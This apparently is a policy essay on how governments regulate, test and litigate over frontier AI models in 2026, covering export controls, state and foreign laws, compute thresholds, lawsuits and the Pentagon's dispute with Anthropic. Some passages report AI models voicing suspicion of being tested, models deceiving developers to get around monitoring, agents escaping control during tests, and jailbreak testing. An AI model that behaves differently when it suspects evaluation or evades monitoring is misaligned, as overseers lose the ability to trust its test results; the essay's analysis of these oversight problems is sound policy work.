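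Conner's argument rests on the claims that officials set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets early access, decide when the public gets access, and have made it too risky for a company to refuse.

The claim about standards is the hardest to check. The NSA's classified test determines which models the framework covers, but it doesn't set a standard they must meet before release. Under the order alone, a model found to be very good at hacking could still go on sale once the government's 30 days were up. Fable 5's new guardrails suggest that officials bargained over its safeguards, but other developers can't tell from that case whether their own safeguards would be good enough.

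The evidence that officials help choose early users is much stronger. The order provides for it, OpenAI gave the government its partners' names, and the withheld messages identify partners cleared for access. Developers seem to propose the names, so the government's role is closer to approving a list than to drawing one up.

Officials also controlled public release dates for a while. Anthropic could not restore Fable 5 until Commerce lifted its controls, and OpenAI waited for approval. There is less evidence that officials have controlled release dates since July. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable without any publicly known order against them. Officials may have approved those releases privately, or may have had no objection.

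Whether companies can refuse depends on what they believe would happen if they did. The June 12 letter was not a punishment for refusing to join the framework, which did not exist yet, and Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Still, OpenAI received its request while its main competitor's best models were offline, and could easily imagine getting a similar letter. Conner calls this an implicit threat. That is a reasonable inference from the timing, though OpenAI may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer.

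Another essay in Just Security raises the main legal objection, which is that the president cannot create a compulsory permit system without a statute, and courts would quickly block one without a plausible statutory basis. This is a good reason to say that no general license exists in law. It may also help explain why the government makes requests, since a court has little to review when a company agrees to one.

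Conner's description fits June and early July of 2026 well. For two and a half weeks, Anthropic needed a license to serve foreign users. The public evidence since then supports only the narrower conclusion that officials help select early users and can threaten to use export controls again. Unlike a drug company, which needs approval to sell a new drug, a developer may launch a model without asking. But the drug company knows what evidence the regulator wants, roughly how long a decision takes and how to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the June action as "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

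### Chips and a stake in OpenAI

Chip export controls affect which foreign companies can build a model that competes with an American one, though they do not decide when an American company releases its own. The Biden administration began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 it went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy.

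The rule would also have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models with unpublished weights trained using at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities ranging from a single worldwide licensing system to targeted controls on places where smugglers buy chips.

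If the rule had survived, developers would at least have had a published threshold for controls on models. But the rule might not have changed what happened to Fable 5, because it covered transferring model weights rather than answering customers' questions.

The administration has also reversed itself on sales to China. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a license to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. It agreed to allow those sales in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China a considerably stronger chip, the H200, if the government received 25%. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 for reviewing such sales case by case.

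These payments give the government a financial reason to approve exports. The government receives $2.5 billion if Commerce allows $10 billion of H200 sales at the 25% rate, and nothing if Commerce refuses because the chips would help China's military.

A federal stake in an AI developer would create a similar conflict. The administration and OpenAI have discussed a 5% stake, but the talks do not appear to have produced a deal. The government set a precedent in the chip industry when it took roughly 10% of Intel in August 2025.

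A 5% stake would not give the government control of OpenAI, because the foundation appoints the directors, but the government already has powers that no ordinary shareholder has. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion. Delaying an OpenAI model would put some of that value at risk, and taking Anthropic's model offline would help a company the government partly owned. Officials might decide both cases honestly, but competitors would have reason to doubt it. Nonvoting shares would not solve this, because the government would still have money at stake.

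A government stake in OpenAI could also give the public part of the profits from AI, which is a legitimate reason to want one. An independent fund could hold the shares so that the officials who review models don't control them. But the president would still be responsible for a government that profits when OpenAI does.

### Emergency powers and favoritism

The government needs some way to act quickly. If officials learn that foreign hackers can unlock a model's most dangerous abilities, they can't wait for Congress to pass a law. Explaining the action publicly could also teach attackers the method. Similar reasoning supports keeping a test classified, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

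These arguments support an emergency hold much better than they support secret rules. The need for speed may explain why Anthropic had ninety minutes on June 12, but not why the public still could not read a seven-page framework in November. Without revealing any test questions, officials could publish the steps of a review, its deadlines and how to contest a decision.

Secret evidence need not rule out an appeal either, since American judges already examine classified material in private in surveillance cases. Export law offers companies much less protection, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary process for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but it may lose weeks of sales before a judge rules.

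Critics also fear favoritism. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on how customers could use their technology. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over such limits months before the June letter. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public could not find out if it did as long as the list of partners is secret.

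CEPA argues that the June action also hurt people who used the models to defend computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that all software has vulnerabilities and asks whether the government may now shut down an American model whenever someone finds one. Commerce has no comparable way to switch off a Chinese model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. A foreign company that fears another sudden shutdown may therefore choose a model that the US government can't withdraw.

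Anthropic and Conner both accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, and want Congress to set the terms. Anthropic asks for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Conner would allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn them. Under such a law, Commerce could still have acted on June 12, but it would have had to show a judge more than the verbal description that Anthropic says it received.

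## What legislatures, regulators and courts require

The European Union, China and several American states have passed laws on training or releasing frontier models, but Congress has not. These laws differ most in when the government can intervene. China can refuse a public AI service before it launches, and the EU can order a model off the market afterwards. California and New York mainly require developers to describe their safety work and report accidents.

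| | European Union | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Interim Measures on generative AI |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, with extra duties for "systemic risk" | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, with similar thresholds | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
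| Main duties | Document models, test them, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report incidents | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Pass a security assessment and file with the state before launch |
| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries |
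| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Suspension of the service; up to 5% of yearly revenue for grave misuse of personal data |
| Use so far | Power to fine since August 2026; no publicly known fine | In force since January 2026; no publicly known penalty | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Hundreds of approved services; thousands of products penalized or removed |

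### The European Union's power to recall a model

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The provider must reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

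A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. It can still argue that the model is not dangerous enough to count.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. In the United States, by contrast, the government had to stretch an export law to take Fable 5 offline. The Commission can also impose large fines. A fine of 3% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, which passed $400 billion, would be about $12 billion.

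The duties took effect in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties with fines until August 2, 2026. In the meantime, most large developers signed a code of practice that sets out one way to meet them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to move these rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates for the duties on developers of general-purpose models did not change.

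Europeans need a statute like this because they can't easily rely on their constitutional rights against a developer. Marciniak explains that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law, but that not every private business decision can be challenged under it.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards but requires developers to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to the National Law Review.

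A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 while having a weak framework, as long as it described the framework honestly. It would break the law if it published a strict framework and ignored it, or made materially false statements about the risks from its models. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must give state officials summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, but the California Legislature exempted those summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law, so voters mostly can't learn from them.

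*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the purpose of mandatory disclosure as generating evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait, so the state first makes companies disclose what they know. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

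The argument depends on the state getting the evidence, but SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone is killed or injured. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer has to report it only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the escapes and break-ins of 2026 physically hurt nobody, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to report many of them, even though they are the kind of early warning the law was supposed to collect. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the organizations that can check what companies tell it.

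The fine is small for these companies. Anthropic spent about $1 million every 13 minutes on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A public finding that a developer had lied about safety might cost it far more in lost business and lawsuits than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office to oversee developers. Illinois has passed a similar law.

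California's legislators are reconsidering SB 53 less than a year after it took effect, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). In 2026 they also passed two laws that set up a system for certifying independent AI auditors. De Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the state has until 2029 to get its registry of auditors fully running, and that neither law requires an audit of any model yet.

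On December 7, the first day of the new session, legislators introduced much stronger bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. Another, SB 27, would limit how much of its compute a company can use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using new models for research. That last rule resembles the 14-day wait Anthropic has imposed on itself. A third, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. These bills may change or fail.

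### China's approval before launch

Under measures in force since August 2023, a company in China must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Chinese law has no compute threshold, and in practice the requirement covers most chatbots. The administration had accepted filings for 346 services by March 2025.

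A national standard indicates what the tests involve. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The first category of forbidden content covers violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state.

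The Chinese government can veto a model's release, but it has used that power mainly to control what people read. Its rules do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they place no limit on training. A Chinese lab could build a model capable of serious hacking and use it internally without filing under the rules.

Regulators also act after products launch. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the Cyberspace Administration of China took action against more than 3,500 apps and other AI products.

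The Chinese state can influence developers in ways that no AI statute describes. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. This affected which chips their engineers could use to train models. Earlier that year, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States.

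The Chinese government has also blocked a sale. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. The Commerce Ministry opened a review the next month. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In April the government prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. A company that leaves China may therefore still need the Chinese government's approval to sell itself.

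### Counting operations

European and American legislators used training compute as a stand-in for capability so that they could identify dangerous models before anyone had tested them. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, it is hard to manipulate, and small companies can see immediately that they are far below the threshold.

The two laws count it differently. The AI Act counts all the computation used to improve a model before release, and its preamble lists pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text that another model writes. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. It does not mention synthetic data. Consider an imaginary model:

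| Activity | Operations | EU count | California count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | Not listed |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Threshold | | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Result | | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not a frontier model |

The model is at eleven times the European threshold but 20% below California's, which doesn't count synthetic data. Even if California did count it, a developer could stay below the threshold by generating slightly less.

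This matters because, as Kaplan reports, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of Claude Opus used fewer.

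If so, California and New York would not treat those Opus models as frontier models, although some were among the best in the world. The EU would very likely still include them, because its threshold is a tenth of California's. China would require a filing for any of them offered to the public there.

Anthropic would remain subject to SB 53 as long as it had trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations. It would have to publish a framework, but not a transparency report for each smaller model. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. The gap matters more when a developer would rather publish nothing and could build an advanced model below that threshold.

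The gap will probably grow. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but warns that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that pace, developers could match a model that needs 10^26 operations today with half as many in 16 months and a tenth as many in about four and a half years. Kaplan's figures suggest that the first halving has already happened.

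LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) had warned that fixed numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, but defended thresholds as a way to keep a law narrow. California partly addressed this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The legislature must adopt any change, as Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) explains. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new statute, unless the Parliament or the member states object.

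Legislators could also use other tests:

- **Revenue.** A $500 million threshold on its own would include Anthropic however efficiently it trained its models. California instead requires a company to meet the revenue test and the compute test. Revenue alone would miss a well-funded lab that had not started selling, and would include companies whose models are harmless.
- **Capability.** A law could apply to any model that helps a novice make a weapon or hacks at an expert level. This is closest to what legislators worry about, but someone has to test the model first, and developers currently do most of the testing. The EU offers a partial version, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 after considering its benchmark results, its number of users and other criteria.
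- **Pretraining loss.** This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so a lower number means a better model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that labs agree on limits based partly on loss. Loss would take better algorithms into account, which compute does not. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could make a model much more capable at that stage without changing its score.

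SB 27 would instead cover a company's compute as a whole. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and serving customers. A company could not avoid this requirement by training several smaller models. However, it would probably still have to train one model with more than 10^26 operations to count as a frontier developer, unless the legislature changed that definition too.

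A low compute threshold works best as a first filter, followed by capability tests that exempt harmless models from the heavier duties. The EU's design is closer to this than California's. The disadvantage of the EU's design is that many ordinary models will soon exceed its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and their developers will have to spend money showing that the models are not dangerous.

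### Lawsuits after the harm

Prosecutors and consumer agencies can act without an AI statute. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and its controlling foundation in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

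The suit rests on two older laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law, which governments have long used against harms such as river pollution, covers interference with rights shared by a whole community.

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If he can prove this, it supports the claim of deception better than the break-in does, because a company can have an accident without misleading anyone.

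OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs' problems could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time, but they would not excuse a false statement by the company.

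A judge who sided with California could order several things:

- **Changes in conduct.** Bonta wants binding orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, or appoint a monitor.
- **Penalties.** The law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the judge counted 80 incidents and two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. If the judge counted a million misled Californians, it would be $2.5 billion per defendant.
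- **Repayment.** OpenAI could have to return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations.

California judges have sometimes counted violations liberally. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of medical implants. Public nuisance is a riskier basis for a lawsuit. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid award against the same company because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far.

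Florida had sued first, on June 1, 2026, over harm to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state named Altman personally and wants damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation. The ten counts include negligence and strict liability, under which even a careful seller can be liable for a defective product. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of safety and ignored repeated warnings from experts. Florida has also been criminally investigating a shooting at Florida State University since April, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

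Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is at an earlier stage. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

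If the Federal Trade Commission brought a deception case against an AI developer, it would probably seek a settlement. Settlement orders often last 20 years, and a company that breaks one faces fines for each violation. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek the deletion of algorithms, which could cost the company more. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms built with users' pictures, and it has used the same remedy since. An order to delete a frontier model would destroy an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The agency has never sought an order on that scale, and to get one it would have to connect the model itself to the deception.

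Litigants can obtain emails and testimony that no disclosure law would reach, and a court order is legally binding on a company, unlike its own framework. But lawsuits start after something has gone wrong and can take years. A judge can issue a temporary order sooner if the state shows that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm. Fear of being sued may also make companies more careful, or lead their lawyers to advise them to write less down.

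### Bills before Congress

Proposals in Washington range from light testing requirements to a ban. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing program. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill uses the 10^26 threshold, so it has the same gap as California's law.

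Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that current products already have some of those traits. This is a serious problem for the bill as written, because a ban on future systems needs criteria that exclude today's. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

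Anthropic has written its own bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording because it was not precise enough.

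Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for a much stricter law than this draft. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may have thought the weaker version was more likely to pass. Legislators can find out by asking the company to support a bill with the stricter terms.

The dispute over state AI laws may matter as much as any new federal requirement. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. California's attorney general and many others objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop the proposal. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a judge can override them.

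The current attempt, a bipartisan discussion draft called the *Great American AI Act*, is narrower. For three years, it would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it. As written, it could conflict with some of California's new proposals for testing and controlling development. Bonta's suit would probably be safer because it relies on laws that apply to every business.

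Companies have a fair argument for one national rule. Each state could define an incident differently, and a developer can't easily train a different model for each state. But a federal law that overrides state rules without replacing them would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. The strength of the law's own rules therefore matters more than the override alone.

The November midterms made a law more likely. Democrats won both houses, so they will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings. They will also be able to issue subpoenas, including for the framework on model releases that the White House has refused to publish. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach the president,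 and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses. Republicans can therefore block a law, though several of them, including Hawley, want stricter rules.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions before it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry. The year before, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill, opposed by OpenAI, Google and Meta, that would have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

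New York's legislature passed an AI bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Industry groups had asked for a weaker law, but Hochul also wanted to match California's, so lobbying may not explain the whole reduction.

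AI companies have lobbied for different rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while other developers argued for a single federal standard. The split extended to campaign funding. Leading the Future, a group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stricter safeguards.

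Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide many races. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters rejected the industry's position. They do show that spending more than $100 million was not enough to secure a friendly Congress. Candidates who have seen this may be less afraid to vote for a strict law, though the same companies can still lobby over its wording, as they did in Sacramento and Albany.

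## States as testers, buyers and users of AI in safety-critical work

Even without a new AI law, a government can test a model, refuse to buy one, or decide whether software may write prescriptions. It has the most influence over safety-critical applications because it commands the armed forces, licenses doctors, and runs or regulates many essential services. But officials depend on developers to let them examine models, and sometimes to tell them when something has gone wrong.

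### Testers without a veto

The UK AI Security Institute had been testing leading models for two years when it released its first public overview in December 2025. The tests cover hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and influence over people, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute advertises "priority access to top models", including some not yet on sale. Developers grant that access voluntarily, since no British law requires it.

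The UK's AI Security Institute has had its clearest effect on safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules, and work with developers to strengthen the protections. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a weakness in every system they tested.

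Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart, CAISI, can stop a release. If their testers found a serious danger, they could warn the developer and their own government, but a body with the legal power to intervene would have to act, as the Commerce Department did in June with export controls. In American car safety, by contrast, government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) points out.

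CAISI is also very small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

The administration hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name matches an order that Trump signed on September 29. According to Görgen, the order tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents.

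Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear that officials might soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but while the center publishes nothing, outsiders would have trouble telling whether officials had softened its findings.

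A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would give the center a basis in law and authorize its funding. A House committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but it will expire on January 3 unless Congress passes it first. The bill would make the center harder to abolish, but would not necessarily make developers hand over their models.

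The developer usually learns of a problem before the testers do, or at the same time, because it runs its own tests and receives the institute's results privately. The British institute then publishes some of what it finds. In the United States, the public now depends mostly on what developers choose to report.

### When a model suspects a test

Testers learn less from access to a model if it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in its December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

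Clean test results can be much weaker evidence of a model's ordinary behavior if the model detects signs of a test. If testers see no bad behavior in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 trials, that limit is about 0.3%. But suppose the model behaved well in 960 of those trials only because it detected signs of a test. Only the other 40 would be evidence of its ordinary behavior, and the limit would rise to about 3/40, or 7.5%, which is 25 times higher.

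That is close to the worst case. A model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. But testers can't easily tell when this happens, and the few cases that arouse no suspicion may differ from the rest. According to Help Net Security (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 voices such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

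Governments could rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring how models behave afterwards. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats monitoring during use and investigating incidents as parts of oversight, alongside early audits. But for most models, the developer or its cloud company holds the records that monitoring requires, and a state is more likely to see them when it is the customer.

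### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military has used Claude in its operations since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration has since renamed the Department of War, gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That autumn it approached Anthropic about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal platform, and objected to a clause in the company's terms of use. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) reports that the clause barred customers from using Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or build autonomous weapons. The department wanted wording that allowed "all lawful uses".

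Neither side changed its position. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes emails in which Dario Amodei kept to the same two limits with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either use. He said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The dispute was therefore more about whether a supplier could forbid these uses than about whether the military should pursue them.

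On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) says the government more typically gives that label to firms it suspects of ties to hostile states. Hours after the government acted, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

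The ban on contractors was potentially far more costly to Anthropic than losing the contract. Even if the contract's full $200 million had been paid in one year, it would have been about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter. But many large companies, including the cloud providers Anthropic depends on, do some work for the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two procurement laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

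| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order to all agencies, the ban on contractors and one supply chain designation | A second designation, made on March 3 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the measures for the time being | April 8: left the designation in force during the case |
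| Main ruling | August 27: the government acted illegally | September 25: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest known position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13; no decision by November 20 |

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its own model, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

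The appeals court deferred more to the military. In April it weighed a fairly contained financial loss to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the department enough evidence that the model could be unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

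Much depends on how broadly judges read the statute, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" it, to disrupt its use. A hidden switch that disabled Claude in combat would clearly qualify, but a refusal the supplier wrote into its terms before the sale fits much less naturally. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

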